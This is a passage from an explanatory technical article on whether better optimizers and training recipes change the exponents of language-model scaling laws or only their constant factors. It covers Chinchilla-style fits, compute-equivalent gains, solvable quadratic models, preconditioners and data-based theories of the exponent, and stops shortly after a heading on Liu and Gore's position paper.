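# Whether better optimizers and training recipes change scaling exponents or only constant factors

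## What it means to change a scaling exponent

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured in nats, so a lower loss is better. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows over many orders of magnitude, and researchers call the formulas they fit to this decline scaling laws.

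Researchers also improve the training method itself by replacing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), redesigning the network, or altering the training recipe (the learning-rate schedule, batch size and similar choices). If such a change affects only the constant factor in the scaling law, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for the largest. A change to the exponent can instead make loss fall faster as compute grows. The proportion saved then increases with scale, and a modest advantage in a small experiment becomes a large one in a frontier run.

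### The power law

The basic law, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it for any one measure of scale, is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where L is the loss and C the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at unlimited scale. The coefficient A and the exponent a govern the rest, the reducible loss L − E. Taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

which is a straight line on log-log axes, with slope −a and a height set by A. A smaller A lowers the whole line and leaves it parallel to the old one. A larger a tilts it.

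Typical exponents are small. At a = 0.15, ten times the compute lowers reducible loss by about 29%, and halving that loss takes about a hundred times the compute. This is why a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

No theorem guarantees that a scaling law will be a straight line on a log-log plot. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

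### From parameters and tokens to compute

Compute buys two things, a bigger model and more training data, and the most widely used scaling law keeps them apart. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers (the standard network design for language models) with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods of analysis was to fit the formula

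L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained in the same study. They interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss of an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the shortfall of a perfectly trained transformer that has only N parameters. The term B/D^β covers the fact that real training stops after a finite number of steps on a finite sample. An optimizer acts most naturally on this last term.

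Each parameter costs about six operations per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget the developer can choose N freely, and D then has to equal C/(6N). Substituting this into the law gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the parameter term but leaves fewer tokens, which swells the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the balance point:

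α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), D_opt = G^(−1)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the same steps and points out that when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the law makes both reducible terms fall at the same rate, as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The compute exponent along the compute-optimal frontier is therefore

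a = αβ/(α+β), or equivalently 1/a = 1/α + 1/β

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a ≈ 0.154.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" says that future models and training approaches, which would include new optimizers, should try to raise its fitted exponents for parameters and data. Both are well below 1/2. Theory for simple cases suggested a parameter exponent near 1/2, and 1/2 is also the best convergence rate the paper cites for the data term.

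### What an optimizer does to a gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, estimated at each step from a small batch of data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by one number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. It usually uses momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Because every direction gets the same learning rate, that rate must be small enough not to overshoot in directions where the loss is very steep, which makes progress slow in directions where it is nearly flat. A preconditioner is any rescaling of the gradient that speeds up progress in those flat directions.

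*Adam* (2014) introduced a preconditioner that rescales the update to each weight separately. In the notation of *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026), each step updates a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, then moves each weight by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 100 and another a steady gradient of 0.01, m/√v settles near 1 for both, so they move at about the same speed. AdamW, the usual default for language models, adds a correction from *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017). Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly during training. Common implementations of Adam added this shrinkage to the gradient, so it was rescaled too, whereas AdamW applies it separately.

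Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list. It runs SGD with momentum, then replaces the update for each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix, according to NVIDIA's *orthogonalized optimizers* documentation. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, by amounts called its singular values. Orthogonalizing makes these amounts equal, so directions that were small in the raw update move as far as the dominant ones. A short iterative procedure, Newton–Schulz, approximates the orthogonal matrix by repeated matrix multiplication. Shampoo and SOAP, two other matrix-based optimizers, build their preconditioners from running statistics of each gradient matrix, according to *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026).

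These methods take longer per step. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that Newton–Schulz takes between 2% and 17% of wall-clock training time, depending on the training setup. Savings measured in steps or tokens therefore somewhat overstate the savings in time, and studies that use different measures can report different gains for the same optimizer.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements to optimizers and training recipes can be compared by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one's loss. Researchers have often quoted this gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. An improvement is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent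 otherwise.

Suppose the old method follows L = E + A1·C^(−a1) and the new one L = E + A2·C^(−a2), with the same E. The old method spends C_old. The new one reaches the same loss at the budget C_new that satisfies

A2·C_new^(−a2) = A1·C_old^(−a1)

Solving for C_new and dividing gives the gain in terms of the old method's budget:

C_old/C_new = (A1/A2)^(1/a2) · C_old^(1 − a1/a2)

Solving for C_old instead gives it in terms of the new method's budget:

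C_old/C_new = (A1/A2)^(1/a1) · C_new^(a2/a1 − 1)

If the exponents are equal, compute cancels out of both formulas and the gain is (A1/A2)^(1/a) at every budget. If they differ, the gain is itself a power law in compute, and the two conventions give different numbers. For example, if the old method has an exponent of 0.10, the new method has 0.15, and their lines cross at 10^18 FLOP, the new method needs 10^22 FLOP to match an old-method run of 10^24, a gain of 100. The old method would need 10^27 FLOP to match a new-method run of 10^24, a gain of 1,000. A paper could correctly report either figure as "the gain at 10^24 FLOP".

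The choice matters for effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, relative to a fixed reference method. Effective compute is the budget the reference method would need for the same result, so the multiplier should be the gain in terms of the new method's budget. In the example, 10^24 physical FLOP equal 10^27 effective FLOP. Multiplying by the other figure would give 10^26, which is too low by a factor of ten.

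Forecasters seldom have both curves. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain, much as economists infer productivity growth from output that labour and capital do not account for. The paper's appendix contrasts the usual model with an extreme one, in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally only while training compute T exceeds the level of the algorithms. If compute stops growing in that model, capability stalls at T², however good the algorithms become.

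The same distinction applies when researchers measure capability by benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, and its main estimate assumes that algorithmic progress only shifts the line. An appendix considers progress that changes the slope instead, so that the capability gain at a given compute budget increases with the size of the budget, but leaves measuring that effect to future work.

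### How large a change of slope would be visible

At an exponent of 0.15, a new method with a fixed 1.4x compute gain multiplies reducible loss by 1.4^(−0.15), a reduction of about 5% at every scale. If the method also raises the exponent from 0.150 to 0.155, and has the same 1.4x gain at 10^20 FLOP, the gain grows about 1.6-fold by 10^26 FLOP (1.56-fold if that is the old method's budget, 1.58-fold if it is the new one's). The table compares the two cases at equal physical compute, for an old method with a reducible loss of 0.9 nats at 10^20 FLOP, about what the Chinchilla law gives there.

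| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss (nats) | Loss saved, fixed 1.4x gain | Loss saved, exponent raised to 0.155 | Gain with the raised exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.900 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 1.40 |
| 10^22 | 0.451 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 1.63 |
| 10^24 | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 1.90 |
| 10^26 | 0.113 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 2.22 |

The absolute reduction in loss shrinks with scale in both cases, even where the compute gain is rising. Two loss curves that converge on an ordinary plot therefore don't show that an optimizer's advantage is fading, because the gap has to be converted into compute first. The two cases are also hard to tell apart, since at 10^22 FLOP, a hundred times the starting budget, they differ by 0.01 nats, about half a percent of the total loss.

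Published fits are too imprecise to settle a difference as small as the 0.005 in the example. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a figure and refitted the law. They obtained α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, each with a standard error of 0.02, whereas the original fit had 0.3392 and 0.2849 before rounding. The refitted values imply a compute exponent of about 0.178 instead of 0.154. Although the two estimates come from largely the same runs, they differ by nearly five times 0.005. Much of the discrepancy arose because the original fitting procedure stopped before it converged. Even the corrected fit leaves a standard error of roughly 0.007 on the compute exponent, if the errors in α and β are independent.

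The early stop also made the reported uncertainty far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval only 0.001 wide for β/(α+β), the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered the data points again by a more exact method and found an interval about 0.045 wide, which agrees with the refit.

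Comparing two optimizers on the same models and data can give smaller errors than these figures, because some of the errors cancel. It is still hard to separate the exponent from the coefficient over a narrow range of scales, since a steeper line with a larger coefficient fits almost as well as a shallower line with a smaller one. Volkova and colleagues found this trade-off in their fits for individual optimizers.

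### Exponents in parameters, in data and in compute

A claim that a method "improves the scaling exponent" may refer to the exponent for model size, for data or training steps, or for compute. When each run uses fresh data at a fixed batch size, tokens are proportional to steps, so the data and step exponents are the same. The compute exponent usually changes much less.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which established these laws for language models, reported exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data, 0.76 for the number of training steps and 0.050 for compute. It also showed that the reciprocal of the compute exponent is the sum of the reciprocals of the exponents for steps, model size and batch size (0.21). That sum is about 19, which gives a compute exponent of 0.052, close to the measured 0.050. The model size exponent contributes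 most to the sum because it is the smallest. If a better optimizer doubled the step exponent from 0.76 to 1.52, the compute exponent would therefore rise only from 0.052 to 0.054.

The Chinchilla law is more balanced, but an improvement in the data exponent β still only partly carries over to the compute exponent. Raising β by 10%, from 0.28 to 0.308, raises the compute exponent by about 5%, to 0.162. Even an optimizer that eliminated the data term could not raise the compute exponent above α = 0.34, because lowering the loss would still require more parameters. A correct proof that one algorithm converges with a better exponent in steps, for a model of fixed size, can therefore imply very little about the compute-optimal frontier.

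Exponents from different studies also measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws without an irreducible loss term, so their 0.050 is the slope of total loss. In the Chinchilla law, total loss has a slope of about 0.054 near 10^20 FLOP, while reducible loss has a slope of 0.154. The data and the tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into tokens) also affect the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a compute exponent of 0.093 to their own small transformers and note that Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different data. Only exponents from the same experimental setup, fitted in the same way, can show what an optimizer or an architecture has changed.

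The compute exponent also depends on how the developer divides the compute budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised letting the number of tokens grow only as C^0.27. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much worse that policy performs if the Chinchilla law is true, and they class the switch to the better division as a scale-dependent improvement that is not a simple exponent change. This is right for α and β, which do not change. But the slope of the compute curve does eventually change, because under the older policy the data term falls only as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076), and that term dominates the loss at very large budgets.

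### Gains that vary while the exponent stays the same

A measured gain can rise or fall with scale even when the two methods have the same exponent in the long run. Suppose a new method needs half the compute of the old one plus a fixed overhead of 10^19 FLOP. Where the old method uses 10^19 FLOP, the new one needs 1.5 × 10^19, a gain of 0.67, so it does worse. The gain is 1.67 where the old method uses 10^20 FLOP and 1.96 where it uses 10^21, and then levels off at 2. If the old exponent is 0.15, a researcher who measured the gain only at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP would infer a new exponent of 0.161 and predict a gain of 4.4 at 10^26 FLOP. Some optimizer benchmarks have found speedups that shrink as models grow. Such a speedup may settle at a smaller constant or keep shrinking, and a few model sizes will rarely show which.

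Real frontiers are curved. Hoffmann and colleagues saw curvature in theirs, so straight lines fitted to the small runs and to the large runs gave different projections. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla law on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the law's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A fitted exponent is therefore best read as the slope over the range the experiment covered.

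A difference in irreducible loss, E, can also look like a change in exponent. Gundlach and colleagues argue that E is a property of the dataset and should be the same for every model trained on it, and the gain formulas above assume this. If two methods share A and a = 0.15, and the old one again has 0.9 nats of reducible loss at 10^20 FLOP, but the new one's E is 0.01 nats lower, the gain grows from 1.08 at 10^20 FLOP to 1.76 at 10^26. That is about 1.6-fold, the same growth as raising the exponent from 0.150 to 0.155 produced. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error on E was 0.03, three times that difference in E.

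## Solvable models in which the optimizer changes the exponent

An optimizer can change a scaling exponent even in a model as simple as a quadratic loss with a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones. Gradient descent learns the steep directions quickly and the flat ones slowly, and the combined progress makes the loss fall as a power of the number of steps. A method that speeds up learning in the flat directions enough makes the exponent larger.

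### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

A quadratic loss splits into independent directions, the eigendirections of its curvature matrix. Direction i contributes ½·h_i·e_i² to the loss, where the eigenvalue h_i is the curvature in that direction and e_i is the remaining distance to the minimum. The gradient there is h_i·e_i, so a gradient descent step of size γ multiplies e_i by (1 − γh_i). After k steps the reducible loss is

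½ Σ h_i · (1 − γh_i)^(2k) · e_i(0)²

The steepest direction limits the step size γ for every direction. Fifty steps remove more than 99% of the error in direction i if γh_i is 0.1, but only about 5% if γh_i is 0.001.

Bach (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization*, works out the total when the eigenvalues fall as i^(−p) and the squared initial errors fall as i^(−q). The exponent p describes the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) and q describes the target. A larger q means that more of what the model has to learn lies in the steep directions. Direction i takes about i^p steps to learn, so after k steps gradient descent has learned roughly the first k^(1/p) directions. The loss that remains is the sum of i^(−p−q) over all the later directions, and such a sum, starting at i = m, is proportional to m^(−(p+q−1)). Putting m = k^(1/p) gives

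loss ∝ k^(−ω), with ω = (p + q − 1)/p = 1 + (q − 1)/p

For example, if p = 2 and q = 0.5, then ω is 0.75, so training for 100 times as many steps reaches 10 times as many directions and cuts the loss by a factor of about 32.

Volkova and colleagues add model size to this picture by letting a model of size d learn only the first d directions. As long as k is well below d^p, they obtain

L ≈ E + C1·d^(−pω) + C2·k^(−ω)

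which has the same form as the Chinchilla law. Once k passes d^p, the model has learned nearly everything it can represent, and the last term falls exponentially. In defence of a quadratic model, they cite studies in which positive eigenvalues dominate the curvature of real networks after early training.

The size term depends only on the spectrum and the target, so the optimizer can change only the step term. If compute per step is proportional to d, the formula for the compute-optimal frontier gives a compute exponent of pω/(p+1), or 0.5 in the example.

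### Momentum that changes the exponent

Nesterov acceleration is a form of momentum that computes the gradient at a point extrapolated slightly ahead along the last move. On a quadratic, the extrapolation grows stronger during training. Accelerated descent needs about 1/√h steps to learn a direction with eigenvalue h, while plain gradient descent needs about 1/h. After k steps, accelerated descent has therefore learned the first k^(2/p) directions, and the loss in the remaining directions falls as k^(−2ω).

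The method also overshoots and oscillates in the directions it has already reached, and the loss from these oscillations falls as k^(−(ω+1)). Whichever part of the loss falls more slowly eventually dominates, so Bach proves that the exponent is the smaller of 2ω and ω+1. At ω = 1, the loss instead falls as log(k)/k².

Volkova and colleagues, citing Bach, give the accelerated exponent as ω+1, but this holds only when ω is above 1. When ω is below 1, acceleration doubles the exponent, so at ω = 0.5 the correct value is 1.0, whereas their formula would give 1.5. The data and step exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models are all below 1, so doubling would be the relevant case if the quadratic model applied directly to language models.

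This theory is also in tension with their empirical law, which gives every optimizer the same exponents. They reconcile the two by assuming that the measured loss equals the theoretical loss raised to the power β/ω, which must differ between optimizers with different ω. The derivation therefore assumes the shared exponent and does not explain it.

When ω is above 1, weaker extrapolation can raise the exponent because it damps the oscillations. Bach considers versions of the method with a parameter ρ, where a larger ρ means weaker extrapolation and ρ = 1 gives the method above. He conjectures that the exponent is the smaller of 2ω and ω+ρ, and has checked this formula symbolically for whole numbers up to 7.

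Gradient noise can cancel the gain. With the noise that arises in least-squares regression, and p above 1, Bach finds that the noise adds a constant amount to the loss under gradient descent but an amount that grows as k^(1/p) under Nesterov acceleration. A method with a better exponent in the noiseless case can therefore be worse once noise dominates. Language models are trained on small random batches, so they may not achieve an exponent derived for exact gradients.

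In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) recover part of the gain with small random batches. Their model applies d parameters to a fixed random projection of the data and is trained on each example once. The targets are noiseless, so the gradient noise shrinks with the loss. The spectrum and target mostly work as in Bach's quadratic, with p equal to twice the data exponent in their notation.

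They first show that ordinary momentum, with its usual fixed coefficient of about 0.9, leaves every exponent unchanged. It acts like SGD with a larger learning rate and so improves only the constant. Their own method, which they call DANA, differs in two ways:

- The momentum averages over a period that lengthens in proportion to the number of steps taken so far.
- The learning rate applied to the momentum shrinks with model size or with time. In the better version it falls as t^(−1/p), because after t steps only about t^(1/p) directions are in play and the noise depends on that number.

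When p is above 1, this version progresses about as far in t steps as SGD would in t^(2−1/p) steps, so the exponent in steps is multiplied by 2 − 1/p. At p = 2 the factor is 1.5, and the number of steps needed to reach the limit set by model size falls from d^2 to d^(4/3). The compute exponent also improves. When p is below 1, the method does no better than SGD, and the paper leaves open whether any algorithm can. The proofs concern simplified differential equations for the average loss, which closely matched simulations of the original algorithm.

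Ferbach and colleagues also tried the method on text, with two-layer LSTMs (an older, recurrent type of language model). When the momentum learning rate fell at rates from t^(−0.6) to t^(−0.9), the fitted compute exponent was better than SGD's, with the best result at t^(−0.7). Slower decay made training diverge, and decay as t^(−1) matched SGD. The theory predicts this pattern. However, the baseline was SGD, which few developers would use for a large language model. In simulations of the solvable model, Adam also appeared to scale like SGD, but they leave the analysis of their momentum combined with Adam to future work.

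### What a preconditioner does to the same sum

Suppose that a preconditioner multiplies the gradient in direction i by h_i^(−r). Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − γ·h_i^(1−r), with a suitably rescaled γ, and direction i takes about i^(p(1−r)) steps to learn. Repeating the argument for gradient descent gives

loss ∝ k^(−ω/(1−r))

The preconditioner reduces the spectrum's exponent from p to p(1−r) and leaves the target unchanged. At r = ½, the step exponent doubles. At r = 1, the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction, so the loss falls exponentially with the number of steps, instead of as a power law, towards the limit set by model size.

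A preconditioner changes the exponent only if its speedup keeps growing as training reaches flatter directions. If it speeds up every direction by at most a factor of ten, gradient descent can match it at any scale with ten times as many steps, so the exponents are equal. Because Adam rescales weights individually, it can equalize progress across directions only to the extent that flat directions line up with individual weights.

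The table shows the example with p = 2 and q = 0.5. The compute column assumes that every step uses the same multiple of d, which leaves out the compute needed to build the preconditioner.

| Method | Directions learned after k steps | Exponent in steps | Exponent in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or SGD | k^0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Dimension-adapted momentum, small batches | k^0.75 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
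| Nesterov acceleration, exact gradients | k | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Preconditioner with r = ½, exact gradients | k | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Preconditioner with r = 1, exact gradients | all at the same rate | exponential | 1.50, apart from a logarithm |

The 1.50 in the last row is the size exponent pω, which caps the compute exponent as α does in the Chinchilla law. The results in the last two rows assume exact knowledge of the curvature. A preconditioner amplifies gradient noise along with the gradient, most strongly in the flattest directions.

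### An experiment with five optimizers

In the workshop paper *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured how such preconditioners change the fitted exponent. They used random-feature regression, in which a network's first layer stays at its random initial values and only its N output weights are trained, so the problem is quadratic in those weights. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions and a covariance spectrum of i^(−(1+s)), so s = 1 corresponds to p = 2 for the inputs. The target was a similar network with 100 features.

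They compared gradient descent with four alternatives. A proxy for AdamW rescales each weight's gradient by the inverse square root of that weight's own curvature. A proxy for Muon applies the inverse square root of the whole curvature matrix (r = ½), and the natural gradient applies the full inverse (r = 1). Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to set the direction.

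The experiment covered six values of s, eight model sizes from 25 to 5,000 and ten random seeds. Ramani and Jain fitted loss against N using the five sizes from 200 up. The table gives the exponents with 95% confidence intervals, and R², the share of the variation that a straight line on log-log axes explains.

| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1.0 | s = 2.0 | R² at s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 | 0.806 |
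| Sign descent | 0.228 ± 0.081 | 0.079 ± 0.192 | −0.007 ± 0.163 | 0.177 |
| AdamW proxy | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 | 0.878 |
| Muon proxy | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 | 0.994 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 | 0.996 |

At s = 1.0 the intervals for gradient descent and the AdamW proxy overlap widely, so the experiment gives little evidence that diagonal rescaling changes the exponent. The Muon proxy is clearly above both. The same ordering appeared when they raised the input dimension to 5,000 or made the target simpler. The low R² values for gradient descent and the AdamW proxy mean that their curves bend, and a single exponent describes them poorly. (The main text puts R² above 0.95 for everything except sign descent at large s, which the appendix contradicts.)

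The bend comes from the training budget. Each iterative method ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, whereas for the natural gradient Ramani and Jain solved directly for the best weights, with very slight regularization. The gap between the two therefore measures how far gradient descent still was from the solution. At s = 1.0 and N = 5,000, gradient descent's loss was about 86% higher than the natural gradient's. If the excess was small at N = 200, the excess at N = 5,000 alone lowers the average slope across the range by about 0.19, nearly the whole difference of 0.196 between the two exponents.

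A quadratic problem with enough data has one minimum, so gradient descent would also reach it if run long enough, and would then have the same exponent as the natural gradient. The main text's claim that the effect goes beyond convergence speed and changes the asymptotic relation between N and loss is therefore wrong for this model. The appendix more accurately describes the result as scaling at a finite budget.

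The experiment kept the number of steps at 2,000 while N rose 25-fold across the fitted sizes, which put gradient descent at a growing disadvantage. Developers don't train language models to convergence either, but they do train larger models for longer. The experiment also leaves out the compute used by the preconditioners. The measured ratio of 2.6 between the Muon proxy and gradient descent is therefore not a ratio of compute exponents. On the idealized quadratic with p = 2, the corresponding ratio along the compute-optimal frontier is 1.5, whatever the target.

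Ramani and Jain predict that the advantage of preconditioning will vanish as s approaches zero, arguing that the spectrum becomes flat. But by their definition, the eigenvalues still fall as 1/i at s = 0, and this spectrum is especially hard for gradient descent.

### Word frequencies and sign descent

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study the 1/i spectrum because it occurs in text. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. If the model is linear and trained with squared error, the eigenvalues of its curvature matrix are the token frequencies, so rare words are the flat directions. They use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. The curvature matrix is diagonal, so the flat directions line up with individual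 weights.

When the vocabulary contains d tokens and token frequencies follow Zipf's law, gradient descent needs about d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the reducible loss to a fraction ε of its initial value. Sign descent needs about √(d/ε) steps if its step size is tuned to the length of the run. For small ε, sign descent therefore lowers the exponent on vocabulary size from nearly 1 to ½.

The result depends on how quickly word frequencies fall. If they fell faster than 1/k, the number of steps gradient descent needs would not depend on d, while sign descent would still need about √d steps, so gradient descent would need fewer steps for a large enough vocabulary.

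On web text with a 32,000-token vocabulary, both methods came close to these predictions. Kunstner and Bach put the speedup at about 100-fold for common vocabulary sizes, but this compares only the powers of d. For this vocabulary, their full formulas give about 14,000 steps of gradient descent and 700 of sign descent to reach 1% of the initial loss, a speedup of about 20-fold.

Scaling studies usually use the same tokenizer for models of all sizes, so the vocabulary does not grow and the theorem does not imply a steeper curve of loss against compute. The theorem could explain a large fixed advantage of Adam over SGD, which would grow only if developers enlarged the vocabulary along with the model. The analysis also leaves out momentum and random batches.

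### Feature learning as a source of better exponents

The models so far keep the features, and therefore the eigenvalues, fixed. Real networks change their features during training, which changes how fast they learn each direction. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) compared a solvable random-feature model with feature-learning networks of several widths, trained for 64 passes through the same data. The random-feature theory correctly described networks with frozen features. The feature-learning networks had substantially different compute-optimal exponents, and their features kept changing throughout training. Bordelon et al. attribute the different exponents to an acceleration that their theory does not capture.

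*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), by the same three researchers, studies this effect. It can arise in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies two sets of weights, so the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other. When the layers are balanced, the network learns each direction at a speed proportional to W, the overall size of the product. W grows as the network learns, so training speeds up.

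Whether this changes the exponent depends on the target. After the equivalent of τ ordinary steps, the network has learned the first τ^(1/p) directions, and W² is the sum of i^(−q) over them. If q is above 1, that sum converges. W levels off, and feature learning brings only a constant speedup. If q is below 1, W² keeps growing, as τ^(1−ω). Each real step is then worth about τ^((1−ω)/2) ordinary ones, so that t real steps are worth about t^(2/(1+ω)), and

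loss ∝ t^(−2ω/(1+ω))

At ω = 0.5 the step exponent rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and for very small ω it nearly doubles. The condition q < 1, which is equivalent to ω < 1, describes a hard target, one with much of its content in the flat directions. This example uses plain gradient descent throughout, and the better exponent comes from a change in the network's parameterization. A steeper curve in an experiment therefore need not come from the optimizer, even when the theory behind it is the same.

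Feature learning could also make a better optimizer's advantage shrink with scale, the opposite of what Ramani and Jain's random-feature results imply. They conjecture that large networks may partly even out their own spectra as they learn, leaving less for a preconditioner to do, but they have not tested this.

### What the models leave out

The size of every predicted gain depends on the spectrum, and the models assume different spectra for language. Token frequencies under Zipf's law give p = 1. Ramani and Jain take s ≈ 1 as typical of language embeddings, which means p ≈ 2. The best momentum setting in the LSTM experiments of Ferbach and colleagues would correspond to p ≈ 1.4, though they caution that the meaning of the parameter is unclear outside their model. These numbers describe different objects, and nobody has shown which of them, if any, governs transformer training. Dimension-adapted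 momentum would raise the step exponent by 50% at p = 2, by 30% at p = 1.4, and not at all at p = 1.

Most of these results also compare a method with gradient descent or SGD, but language model developers want to know what they would gain by switching from AdamW. Only Ramani and Jain include proxies for both AdamW and Muon, and their Muon proxy lacks momentum and normalization. They propose training transformers of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each optimizer on ordinary text and on text with an artificially flattened spectrum. If the theory is right, Muon's advantage in exponent should shrink on the flattened text. They estimate that the experiment would take 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but at about 20 tokens per parameter the sixteen runs would need roughly 1.2 × 10^21. The model sizes also span only a factor of ten, which is a narrow range for detecting a small change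 in exponent.

None of these models includes attention or great depth, and none uses cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimize. The derivations use squared error, whose curvature stays constant during training as long as the features do, whereas the curvature of cross-entropy changes as the predictions become more confident. Ferbach and colleagues note that a theory for cross-entropy might call for a different momentum schedule. In such a theory, the exponent might also be independent of the optimizer, as it is in the one-third law.

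## Theories in which the exponent is fixed whatever the optimizer

In the quadratic models, an optimizer that speeds up learning in the flat directions can steepen the scaling law. In other theories, the exponent depends on things the optimizer does not change. Older theories attribute it to the structure of the data, and a more recent group attributes it to the transformer's output layer, width and depth.

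### Exponents inherited from the data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2024) derives an exponent from geometry. Suppose the inputs lie near a surface of d dimensions inside a space of many more dimensions. The gaps between D training examples scattered over that surface shrink as D^(−1/d). A model that fits the examples has to interpolate across these gaps, with an error that scales as a power of their width. The loss therefore falls as D^(−c/d), where c depends on how smooth the target is. A model with N parameters and unlimited data faces a similar limit, because it can divide the surface into only about N regions.

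The optimizer does not appear in the calculation because the calculation concerns a model that has finished training. A faster optimizer reaches the same loss sooner. The optimizer could still matter if it led to a different solution among those that fit the examples equally well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes this effect, which the geometric argument leaves out.

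Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace the surface with a long list of separate skills. Their argument has three steps:

- The k-th most useful skill comes up in the data with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a network learns the common skills before the rare ones.
- A network that has learned the first n skills still loses the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional to n^(−a). If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−a).
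- If a skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, D examples are enough for about D^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

An optimizer that needs half as many examples of every skill changes only the constant factor. It could change the exponent only if its advantage kept growing as skills became rarer, but that growth is limited because no optimizer can learn a skill from fewer than one example.

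The data exponent a/(1+a) is also the exponent of gradient descent on a quadratic with p = 1+a and q = 0. In the quadratic models, a preconditioner with r = ½ would double this exponent, measured in steps. At a fixed batch size, however, training would then have to learn rare skills before any example of them had appeared, so the doubling assumes exact gradients or batches that grow during training. This limit does not apply to the model of Ferbach and colleagues, in which every example carries a little information about every direction.

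The skills model also implies a relation between the two Chinchilla exponents that the data do not fit well. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the exponents and found α = 0.348, for which the model predicts a β of about 0.26. Their estimate of β was 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

Lavie and colleagues call data structure a leading explanation of scaling laws, but they warn that exponents also depend on feature learning and data preprocessing. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of text. Liu and Gore (2026) say in *Neural Scaling Universality* that this range matches early training, after which the loss falls more steeply, with an exponent near 1/3.

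### Liu and Gore's three mechanisms

Liu and Gore argue in this position paper that the later exponents come from general properties of transformers, so data, architecture details and optimizers would change only the coefficients.

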